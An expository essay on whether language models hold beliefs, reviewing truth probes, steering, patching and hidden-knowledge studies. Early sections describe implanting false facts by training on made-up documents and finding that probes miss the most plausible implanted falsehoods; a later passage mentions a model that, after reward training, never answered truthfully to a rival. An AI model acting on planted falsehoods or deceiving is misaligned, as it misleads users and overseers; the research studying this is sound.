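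Models trained on the documents usually acted on the falsehood even in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, one model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and the researchers tested it by asking it to write code for a smart oven. The trained models mostly stood by the claim when told that their training had included something false, and when another model argued against them over four turns, except when the falsehood was more blatant. Prompted models also acted on the falsehood but often abandoned it when challenged in these ways. Edited models did badly on most of the tests.

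A standard truth probe did not detect the difference between prompting and training. Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to pairs of answers, one giving the falsehood and the other the fact it replaced. They counted a falsehood as successfully implanted if the probe classified it as true and the fact as false. Both prompting and document training scored highly, except on the most blatant falsehoods.

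The probe evidently detected the judgment the model made in that conversation, whether that judgment came from the prompt or the weights. For the trained models, nothing in the prompt asserted the falsehood, so the high reading must have come from how training changed the weights. A probe can thus provide evidence of a standing belief, provided researchers know what else in the text could have produced the reading.

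*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make models hold prompted facts more firmly by training them on documents that assumed whatever facts the prompt stated. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still conceded more easily in long arguments than models trained directly on the falsehood.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, looking for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included in the test 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the topic left out. Because some implanted facts were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims came from made-up documents.

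The probes detected most of the falsehoods. But they missed the most plausible ones that document training had implanted: all of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers found no linear difference between these falsehoods and ordinary knowledge.

Even where a probe did find a difference, the model did not necessarily disbelieve the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims more like suppositions. The probe also relied on features for how normal a text seems. The made-up documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have used that.

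The experiment provides less evidence about whether beliefs are discrete. Each implanted "fact" was a detailed story with supporting background and consequences, so the researchers did not add one belief while keeping the rest fixed. The training did not always produce a single consistent belief either. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

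Model editing comes closest to changing one belief at a time, and it worked worst. Chalmers describes a similar problem in earlier work, where researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". These methods may miss part of what the model stores, or there may be no compact set of weights that corresponds to the belief, and the failures don't show which explanation is right.

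### True or widely believed

Even if a state is lasting and discrete, something has to give it its content. If the truth direction means "true", a model that marks "Paris is in France" along that direction takes Paris to be in France. If the direction means "widely believed", the model instead represents that people widely believe Paris is in France, which is a different belief and could be true even if Paris were in Spain.

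Theories of representation might settle which state of the network is the belief that p, since they are meant to explain what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions set by several such theories, using examples such as colour words and the board game Othello, but a truth direction is a harder case than these.

On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. On Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that p only if, given certain background conditions, it makes p certain. Other versions require only that it make p more likely. Suppose a probe gives 100 statements a high reading: 90 are both true and widely believed, five are true but little known, and five are popular misconceptions. Then 95 are true and 95 are widely believed, so a high reading is equally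 good evidence of truth and of wide belief. The only property all 100 share is being true *or* widely believed, so Dretske's strict standard would favour that property as what the reading represents.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss the same problem for a frog whose brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If its brain state means "fly or bee", the frog never makes a mistake. Likewise, a truth direction that meant "true or widely believed" would be correct about every popular misconception, although we want to say that the model is wrong about them.

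Fodor proposed a way to avoid this. A mule painted to look like a zebra can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it, so the concept represents zebras. This test gives conflicting answers for a truth direction. For facts that a model has picked up from reading, the direction's response to truth seems to depend on its response to common opinion. If everyone had written that Paris was in Spain, the model would presumably have classified that as true. But when the model works out a sum itself, it may reach the correct answer whatever most people think.

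According to teleological theories, a state represents what it was selected to indicate. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a kind of selection, because it favours weights that reduce the model's errors. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and the changes made in training are not.

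If so, it matters which errors training reduces. Predicting text rewards a base model for tracking opinion as well as truth. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal that later training can give states the function of representing the world, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. But human raters reward answers they believe, as Hofweber and colleagues concede. Training on mathematics or programming problems that software can check rewards correct answers regardless of what anyone believes, but only in those subjects. Truth directions also already exist in base models, so later training may have repurposed a state that first served to predict what people write.

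According to structural theories, the relevant states are those whose relations to one another mirror relations in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which GPT-3 could predict the numerical codes that screens use for blues after researchers showed it the codes for some reds. Its colour concepts seemed to be related to one another in the same way as the colours.

The relevant relations for truth are logical. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, at least for clear factual claims. Popular opinion doesn't always follow this rule. Most people have no view on whether the number of stars in the galaxy is even, so neither that claim nor its negation is widely believed. A model whose verdicts followed logic closely would therefore seem to track truth more than opinion. But a consistent set of false beliefs follows the same logic. Goldstein and Levinstein accept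 that structure alone may not settle which of several similarly structured things a state refers to. Millière and Buckner add that the system has to use the structural correspondence, because such correspondences are easy to find.

If a model's verdicts follow proofs and calculations even when common opinion disagrees, all three theories give some reason to prefer "true", at least in mathematics. The choice is much less clear in geography and history, where a model's information comes almost entirely from what people have written.

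### From numbers to propositions

Chalmers calls for a research programme of "propositional interpretability", which would explain what AI systems do by working out their propositional attitudes from their internal mechanisms. He models it on the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 problem of working out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means by his words, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can record nearly everything a neural network computes.

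The goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes over time. For a chess-playing system, it might record the goal of winning and a judgment, held with a credence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. Chalmers is willing to replace belief and desire with more precise categories, and to count any state that represents how things are or should be as a "generalized" attitude. On this account, even a thermostat has attitudes towards the temperature. Such a broad definition helps researchers who want to avoid arguing about minds, but finding a generalized attitude in a language model therefore does little to vindicate folk psychology.

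Even with a complete record of the network's computations, researchers would need a theory that assigns contents to states before they could write the log, and Chalmers says nobody has anything close to a complete one. They may also need facts about the network's environment. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that its oceans are filled with a different substance that looks and behaves like water. Many philosophers conclude that people there have beliefs about that substance and not about water, even if their internal states match ours.

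If they are right, a model trained on that planet's books could have the same weights and probe readings as one trained on ours and still have different beliefs. On a teleological theory, two identical networks could also differ in whether a truth direction means "true" or "widely believed", because their training had rewarded different things. Chalmers suggests including the environmental facts where they are available. Otherwise, researchers can use descriptions that depend less on them, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

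Chalmers sees two limits to probing besides the need for interventions and reliable labels. Probes can find belief-like states, but it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. A standard probe also tests only one proposition, which researchers must choose in advance.

A truth probe partly avoids the last limit, because the same probe works on many sentences. But someone still has to supply each sentence, so the probe can't find a belief that nobody thought to ask about. Chalmers points to work by Feng and colleagues as a step towards a more open-ended method. They trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can detect from the activations that, for example, Greg lives in Italy, without a probe trained for that claim. The method still covers only the kinds of names and relations its designers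 chose, but it identifies what the model's verdict is about, which a truth direction does not.

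## Whether models use what probes decode

Even if a probe finds a state that is about the right thing, the model may never use it. Jay stays at home because he believes that Sally will be at the party, and a state that made no difference to anything he did would hardly count as a belief.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and later layers use only the second. A probe that reads only the first, w = (1, 0), classifies every statement correctly. But if an experimenter changes the activation of a true statement from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), the probe's output switches to "false" while the model still answers "true". Changing the second number would have changed the model's answer. The probe's accuracy can't show which number the model uses, because the two always agree unless someone intervenes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore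 treats readout combined with steering as a stronger test than either alone.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because a network may store the same information in several places. Changing one copy may then leave the output unchanged even though the model normally uses that copy.

### Patching the end of a statement

Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find which activations matter when a model judges a statement. Their prompt labelled two statements, that Tokyo is in Japan (TRUE) and that Hanoi is in Poland (FALSE), and left the model to label a third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They stored the activations from a second version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. Then they reran the Chicago version, swapping in a different activation from the Toronto version each time, and recorded how far the model's preference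 moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations that mattered fell into three groups. The first was at the city's name, where the model presumably represents Chicago or Toronto. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the activations encode the answer the model is about to give. The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Those tokens are the same in both versions, so the activations there can differ only because the model has carried information forward from the city's name. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this third group stores the model's assessment of whether the whole statement is true.

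The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The 70-billion-parameter model showed it for cities but not for Spanish translations, so larger models may not always store this information in the same place. An activation from the Toronto version may encode the city's identity as well as the model's classification of the statement as true or false, in which case patching it would move both.

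### Steering towards true and false

To isolate the verdict, Marks and Tegmark steered the activations at the end of the statement along the directions their probes had found. Kenneth Li and colleagues had introduced a similar method, inference-time intervention, in 2023. It pushes the outputs of attention heads along truth-related directions while a model answers, and it made answers on TruthfulQA more truthful. Marks and Tegmark made the test harder by steering on a subject absent from the probe's training. For example, a direction learned from statements about cities had to change verdicts on Spanish translations, such as the false claim that "silla" means "neighbor".

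They scaled each direction θ so that adding it to the average false activation would raise the probe's output to its value for the average true one. They added θ for false statements, subtracted it for true ones, and measured

PD = average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE),

where the probabilities are those the model gives to the two labels. Let PD⁺ be the value for true statements and PD⁻ the value for false ones, with a star for the value after steering. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is then

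NIE(false → true) = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

NIE(true → false) = (PD⁺* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺).

Suppose, for illustration, that PD⁺ is 0.8 and PD⁻ is −0.7, and that steering raises the value for false statements to 0.5. The effect is (0.5 + 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.8, so steering has closed 80% of the gap between false and true statements. This doesn't mean that 80% of the verdicts have flipped. With an effect of 0.4, PD⁻* would be −0.1, and the model would still slightly favour FALSE on average. An effect above 1 means that steering has raised the value for false statements above PD⁺.

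| Training data for the direction | Method | 13B, false → true | 13B, true → false | 70B, false → true | 70B, true → false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
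| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means direction from the city statements nearly made the model treat true translations as false. This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction when it chooses a label. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, classified the translations about equally well, but its direction had a much smaller effect. Accuracy was a poor guide to a direction's effect in another case too. Adding "smaller than" statements to a probe's training set of "larger than" statements made it more accurate on the translations, but lowered the effects of its difference-of-means direction in the smaller model from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53.

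The way Marks and Tegmark scaled the directions may explain part of the gap between the methods. For difference of means, the scaled θ is μ⁺ − μ⁻, so adding it moves the average false activation to the average true one. For a fitted probe, θ is only the part of μ⁺ − μ⁻ that lies along the probe's direction, w. If μ⁺ − μ⁻ is (2, 6) and w is (1, 0), the fitted probe's θ is (2, 0). Adding either θ to the average false activation gives it the same score on the corresponding probe as the average true activation, but only (2, 6) changes the second coordinate. If that coordinate records whether two places belong together, and later layers rely on it, difference of means will have the larger effect even though it hasn't isolated truth.

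The results for likely text make it harder to treat the steering as evidence of a truth representation. Marks and Tegmark's control probes, trained on likely but nonfactual text, are generally poor classifiers of truth. Yet in the smaller model, steering with the difference-of-means direction from this text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Compared with the effects of the fitted truth probe trained on city statements, these were far larger when steering one way and slightly larger when steering the other.

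Part of the explanation may be that true translations are usually also likely ones, so pushing the model towards "likely" could easily have the same effect as pushing it towards "true". If so, we can't tell from the experiment whether the model relies on truth or on likelihood. Negated translations would make a better test, because their truth and likelihood have a correlation of −0.89. Marks and Tegmark list the strength of this direction among the questions they could not answer.

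The effect of a steering vector doesn't show which direction the model itself uses. If later layers use only the second of two numbers, adding (0, 2), (5, 2) or (−3, 2) will have the same effect on the output, though these vectors point in different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this problem is inherent in steering at a single layer. In several models, they found that perturbations perpendicular to the original vectors worked nearly as well.

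### Steering on ordinary questions

Marks and Tegmark asked the model to label statements as true or false. Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions also affect how a model answers factual questions when nobody asks it for a verdict. They used 1,024 questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer and measured the change in

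log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

Directions specific to one kind of truth or lie raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both changes are small. If the model originally gave the correct answer four times the probability of the wrong one, the first change would raise that ratio to about 4.2 and the second would lower it to about 3.7.

Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the harm done by the general direction. First, the questions test factual knowledge, while the general direction also picks up differences related to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Second, a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones. A probe could then use the mixture to classify statements even if only the specific directions affect the model's output.

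Even the helpful directions did little when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. They worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely on questions where the model was already confident and correct. Ying and colleagues accept that their interventions adjusted the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers. The result is weak evidence against a general truth direction that guides behaviour, because they tested only one model on one kind of task. But it gives a reason not to assume that a direction which controls the labels TRUE and FALSE also controls the model's answers about the world.

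### Taking a probe's direction apart

A probe's direction may mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the two in Gemma-2-9B. They applied a probe based on Bürger's two directions to a model that they had told to answer incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. The probe's score is then approximately

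w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active the feature is. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. That is far more than chance would produce, but it means that most of the features the probe weighted heavily were not the ones that most affected the answer.

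Tiwari and colleagues confirmed the difference by removing features. Removing those that ranked highly on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's reading the most. When the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 9%.

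Some of the mismatch comes from ranking features by alignment alone. A feature can align closely with the probe but contribute nothing to the score because it is never active on these statements. The 16 features chosen by both alignment and activity flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most closely aligned. So this probe does detect something the model uses, but its weights alone don't show which part of its direction that is.

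Conversely, a vector can change behaviour without matching any representation of the relevant concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested four ways of making steering vectors for 950 concepts at five layers of a two-billion-parameter model. If a vector for a concept works by activating the model's representation of it, the features for that concept should be prominent when a sparse autoencoder breaks the vector down. Those features ranked in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

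These vectors may still be related to the concepts, because Shukla's test depends on the autoencoder having found the right features, and *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that concepts are typically spread over many features. But that paper also found that steering a single feature often affects many concepts, even under idealised conditions. A change in behaviour after steering is therefore limited evidence that a vector stands for the concept it is named after, including when that concept is truth.

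### Information that is present but unused

Steering a model along an accurate probe's direction sometimes has no detectable effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that, after reward training, never answered truthfully when dealing with a rival. A probe still recovered the truth perfectly from the model, but small pushes along the probe's direction left the rate of truthful answers at zero in 1,000 trials per condition. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe separated true from false premises with 77% accuracy, but removing what it detected changed the model's output in only three cases, no more than an unrelated control did. Interventions based on a different way of reading the activations worked better, so the failure was at least partly due to the probe's direction.

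Other researchers have looked for unused information by comparing a probe with the model's own answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call the difference "hidden knowledge". They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then defined the model's knowledge, according to a given way of scoring answers, as

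K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

In one example, Gekhman and colleagues used the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. When they scored the answers by how likely Gemma was to produce them, "BMW" came first and K was 3/8. When they asked Gemma whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score, K rose to 5/8. A linear probe on the activations ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K was 1.

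On average, the probe's K was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output-based score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, and 12.5% in a smaller test of Qwen3-32B. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in that state usually recognise the word when they hear it, which is a good reason to say they knew it all along. Models can do something similar, since they showed more knowledge when asked to check an answer than when asked to produce one. But the 40% gap remains after allowing for this kind of recognition, so it measures information that affected neither what the models said nor which answers they endorsed. By the criterion of use, such information is a poor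 candidate for belief, at least until someone shows that it affects the model in another way.

A probe can also rank answers well but score all of them too low to accept. For the Volvo question, the probe's top answer scored only 0.465, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's activations, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The linear model may be working out something that the language model has not. The activations for a region may encode facts about its wealth and industry, and the researchers' labelled examples may teach the linear model how these facts predict, say, unemployment.

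The size of the gap also depends on what researchers compare the probe with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Correctness Is a Direction* that a direction found from 50 labelled examples chose correct answers more often than a method based on the probability of each answer's words, by up to 32 percentage points on science and general-knowledge questions. But in every setting that Gekhman and colleagues tested, probability-based methods of this kind did worse than asking the model whether an answer was correct. Comparing the probe with such a method may therefore overstate how much information the model leaves unused.

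Two related studies found that using activations improved predictions of correctness only slightly. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to information from the output raised the AUROC for detecting wrong multiple-choice answers by 0.03 in one model and 0.06 in another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three percentage points over predictions from features of the question. That paper suggests the gain is small because correctness depends on the world, so the model need not represent it. By contrast, the model itself determines whether it refuses or makes up an answer, so something inside it must encode that. Hidden knowledge probably exists in some models, but its general extent is uncertain.

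### Beliefs, goals and actions

Even a large effect on whether a model labels statements TRUE or FALSE shows only a small part of what beliefs do. Someone who believes that umbrellas keep people dry will say so if asked, but will also take an umbrella when it rains and may buy one for a friend. Their actions depend on what they want as well as what they believe.

Whether a model uses a representation is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, a model that has just read "People" will probably continue with "are", so if an experimenter changes its representation of the word from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely. No single output can serve as the test for a belief, because a truthful speaker and a deceiver both benefit from accurate beliefs but say different things.

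Their umbrella example tests belief better than a label does, because the model has to combine the belief with a goal. Pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" should make the model choose the newspaper for someone who wants to stay dry. The table adds two direct questions about umbrellas and compares a belief with a state that only makes the word "no" more likely.

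| Situation | Usual response | After the push, if the state is a belief | After the push, if the state only favours "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to stay dry and must choose an item | The umbrella | The newspaper | The umbrella |
| The model has to say honestly whether umbrellas keep people dry | Yes | No | No |
| The model has to lie about whether umbrellas keep people dry | No | Yes | No |

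The usual steering experiments test only the second row, where both hypotheses predict the same answer. Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering reliably changed behaviour, which is encouraging. Schouten and colleagues showed that pushing a premise towards falsity affects a hypothesis that depends on it. However, neither result fills in the whole table.

Tiwari's experiment bears on the third row because the model was instructed to answer incorrectly. If removing the shared features had weakened its belief in true statements, some of its lies about them should have changed from "False" to "True". But in a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The features therefore seem to control which word the model outputs rather than what it believes. The model gave the correct answer 40% of the time despite the instruction, and some of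 the 86 changes may come from those cases, but this doesn't explain why so few lies changed to "True".

The umbrella experiment is hypothetical and has a practical problem. A model's training data mentions umbrellas thousands of times, so the model could produce the usual answer from its weights even if an experimenter had changed its judgment about one sentence. It would be better to use a fact that appears only in the text, such as "The blue umbrella has a hole in it", and ask the model which umbrella to take.

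Agents allow researchers to study beliefs and goals together without inventing a separate question for each. In the grid world of *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the researchers combined the probes' estimates of what the model believed with estimates of how much it valued each state, which they inferred from its moves. They analysed 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b and defined the belief-action gap as

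R = maxₐ E[g(a)] − E[g(chosen move)],

where g(a) is the inferred value of the state that move a leads to, and E averages over the states the model might be in, according to the probes. Suppose that a probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is beside the key and a 20% chance that it is elsewhere. Moving right is worth 5 in the first case and nothing in the second, so its expected value is 4. If moving up is worth 2 in both cases and the agent moves up, the gap is 2.

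The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. So its moves fitted the decoded beliefs better after reasoning, although the probes located the agent less precisely by then. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into it anyway.

If a person did this repeatedly, we would doubt either that they held the belief or that we had understood what they wanted. Here the inferred goals are the weaker part of the analysis. With four moves to choose from, the inferred goals predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, so part of the gap may reflect a poor estimate of the model's goals. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two stages, which makes the sizes of the two gaps hard to compare.

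The interventions are more informative. When the model was given reasoning it had written for a different decision, its next move followed that reasoning. Changing activations during the reasoning gave only limited control, even though probes could decode a good deal from activations. For a model that reasons before it acts, the written text may guide the decision more than the activations these probes read.

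## Whether a state causes behaviour because of its content

Suppose the umbrella experiment worked as a defender of belief would hope, and the steered model started telling people to take a newspaper out in the rain. This would show that the activation affects what the model does, but not that it does so because of its content, as folk psychology requires of a belief. When we say that Jay stays at home because of *what* he believes, we mean that his belief causes his behaviour because it is about Sally and the party.

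A state can have a content and cause something without the content making any difference. In Fred Dretske's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) uses to introduce the problem, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass breaks because of their pitch and volume, and nonsense syllables would have broken it too. Content epiphenomenalism is the view that beliefs likewise have contents and cause behaviour, but do not cause it because of their contents. In a 1990 passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, Dretske described something close to this as the prevailing view among materialists.

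One test of whether the word's meaning helped break the glass, though not a fully reliable one, is to ask whether the glass would still have broken if the word had meant something else. It would have, so the meaning seems irrelevant. The test fails in a case from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where the soprano sings the word "shatter" and God has decided to protect the glass if the word means anything else. The glass would then have survived a change of meaning, even though the pitch still breaks it. It therefore matters why an effect depends on a state's meaning, as well as whether it does.

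### The argument applied to steering

The case for content epiphenomenalism in language models is short:

1. Steering changes a model's output by adding a vector to an activation.
2. The vector's effect depends only on numbers: those in the vector, the activation and the weights.
3. What an activation is about depends partly on things outside the network, such as its training history and the world that its training text describes.

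So the content of an activation does no causal work.

The second premise is true by design, since each layer receives only numbers and does arithmetic on them. The third follows from any theory on which history or environment helps to fix content. Dretske compared such contents to the origin of a coin. Whether a coin is a genuine quarter depends on where it was minted, but a vending machine responds only to features that a good forgery would share, so the quarter's being genuine does not explain why it buys a drink.

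Putnam's planet, where the oceans hold a different liquid, provides a matching case. Take two models with identical weights, one trained on that planet's books and one on ours. Each model reads "The glass contains water" and produces the activation (1.5, 0.5). Later layers compute

s = 2 × (first number) + (second number),

and the model answers "Yes" if s is positive. Here s is 3.5, so both models answer "Yes". Researchers on each planet then add the vector (−3, 0). Both activations become (−1.5, 0.5), s falls to −2.5, and both models answer "No". One model has changed its verdict about H₂O and the other has changed its verdict about a different liquid, but this difference in content made no difference to the output.

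One could object that the two outputs differ just as the contents do, because one denies that the glass contains water and the other denies that it contains the other liquid. Critics suspect that the outputs differ only in how we describe them. We could also describe the quarter's effect as "a purchase with genuine money", but this would not show that the vending machine responds to where coins come from.

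### Stich's replicas and Kim's exclusion argument

Cases like this led Stich to argue in 1978 that psychologists should ignore any difference between a person and an exact physical replica, because the two would behave alike. His 1983 book proposed a "syntactic theory of mind", in which psychology's laws describe mental states by their form and causal relations, not by what they are about.

Language models strengthen this position in one way, because companies routinely copy a model's weights onto many machines, whereas replicas of people are science fiction. A law stated in numbers, such as "if s is positive, the model answers 'Yes'", covers both twin models, while a law about beliefs about water covers only one. Stich can therefore argue that content adds nothing to our predictions and makes the laws less general.

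Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument would apply even if content did not depend on the outside world. Suppose that believing something is distinct from the physical state that realises the belief. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, so the physical state is enough to produce the behaviour. The belief then causes the behaviour only if our actions regularly have two sufficient causes, which would be a strange coincidence.

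In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo illustrates the reasoning with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who gives orders at dawn while the courthouse clock strikes and the sun comes up. The clockwork already guarantees that the clock will strike, so the boy's orders are irrelevant to it. The state of his brain likewise guarantees that his finger will move when he decides to point, so his decision seems just as irrelevant to the movement.

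Kim's argument applies to activations as well as contents. It seems to suit networks well because anyone can check that the numbers determine the output, but different chips can realise the same activation with different electrical charges. By Kim's reasoning, only the charges would cause the output, so steering would not show that activations cause outputs either. The same reasoning threatens the causes that biologists and meteorologists cite. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the argument, while others reply that we still have to explain how higher-level properties can be causes. Either way, only the dependence of content on the outside world could give us a reason to count vectors, but not contents, as causes.

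### How content might still explain behaviour

Dretske's own reply distinguishes two kinds of cause. When a room cools, the drop in temperature triggers a thermostat to switch on the furnace. The thermostat switches on the furnace, and doesn't open the garage door, because someone wired it that way, and they did so because the metal strip inside it indicates the temperature. Dretske calls the drop in temperature a triggering cause and the reason for the wiring a structuring cause. He held that the content of a belief is a structuring cause, because it explains why learning connected the belief to the behaviour it now produces.

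Steering a language model provides evidence about triggering causes. A structuring cause would lie in training. Training may have connected a state to the output "TRUE" because the state indicated truth and the connection improved the model's predictions. To test this, researchers would have to change the training instead of the activations. For example, they could train similar models on texts in which truth is more or less useful for predicting the next words, and check whether the connection still forms.

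Critics object that learning also responds only to local, internal features. A training algorithm adjusts weights according to numerical errors, and truth is not part of the calculation. Dretske could answer that the errors would have been different if the state had not correlated with truth. A harder objection is that training is over by the time the model acts, whereas we normally think that Jay's belief matters on the evening of the party. The account also gives content no role in a network that got the same weights by chance. Philosophers discuss a similar case called Swampman, a newly created copy of a person that has no history of its own. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that Swampman's states would not have settled contents at first.

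*Dretske and the causality of reasons* rejects the comparison with thermostats altogether. Dretske had likened the thermostat to a duke who stands up because the queen has entered the room. The paper points out that Dutch speakers can translate "because" as *doordat* only for the thermostat, and as *aangezien*, which introduces a reason, only for the duke. This is weak evidence that reasons aren't causes, since a language may have separate words for two kinds of cause.

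Fodor held that a property is causally relevant if there is a law by which it is sufficient for the effect, even if the law holds only when other things are equal. For instance, it might be a law that a model which represents a statement as true will label it TRUE when someone asks for an honest verdict. The activation for a given statement differs from one model to the next, often even in length, so a law about particular numbers could not cover all models, but a law about content might. This is a good answer to Stich, because although laws about content are less general across imaginary twins, they are more general across the models that researchers actually study. An epiphenomenalist can still reply that the law holds only because of numerical facts about each model, and that those facts, rather than the content, cause the behaviour.

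*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that reverses the twin case by moving a state into a different network. When researchers inserted an activation pattern from Qwen2 into Phi-3, it reliably shifted Phi-3's output in the direction associated with the original input, but the text Phi-3 then generated freely had different content. A state may therefore keep some of its effects in a new network without keeping its content, and we can't tell what a vector is about from its numbers alone.

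Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give content a more modest role. They accept that only the underlying physical state produces the effect, but hold that a higher-level property can still help to explain it. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit says that a property "programs" for an effect if its actual realiser brings the effect about and any other possible realiser would have done so too. Suppose that boiling water cracks a closed flask. A particular molecule may start the crack, but if it had missed, another would have done the same, so it is informative to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling.

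By this standard, representing a statement as true programs for the label TRUE if every activation that represents it as true leads to that label, however the statement is worded. Pettit compares programming with difference-making, which also requires the effect to be absent when the property is absent. Researchers can look for both programming and difference-making by steering a model's representations of statements from false to true and from true to false, as Marks and Tegmark did.

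Yablo thinks beliefs can be causes in the full sense. *Proportionality* (2021) describes one of his examples, a pigeon named Sophie who has learned to peck at all red targets and no others. When she pecks at a scarlet target, it is better to say she pecked because it was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo calls a cause proportional if it is enough for the effect and includes nothing the effect did not need. A belief can be more proportional to an action than the exact brain state that realises it, because a slightly different brain state would have led to the same action.

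The twin models seem to turn this against content, because the detail that the liquid is H₂O looks as unnecessary as the detail that the target is scarlet. Yablo replies that proportionality only compares a cause with its own parts and with the wholes it belongs to. "Scarlet" includes "red", but believing something about water need not include any particular internal state, since there are many ways to think about water. To exclude such beliefs, critics need a much stricter rule, on which a cause has to make every rival redundant without any rival making it redundant. Yablo shows how few causes would pass. If each of these comparisons has even odds, a candidate survives a given rival with a probability of 1/4. Treating the comparisons as independent, the probability that all n candidates fail is

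(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ,

which is 56% for two candidates and 98% for five.

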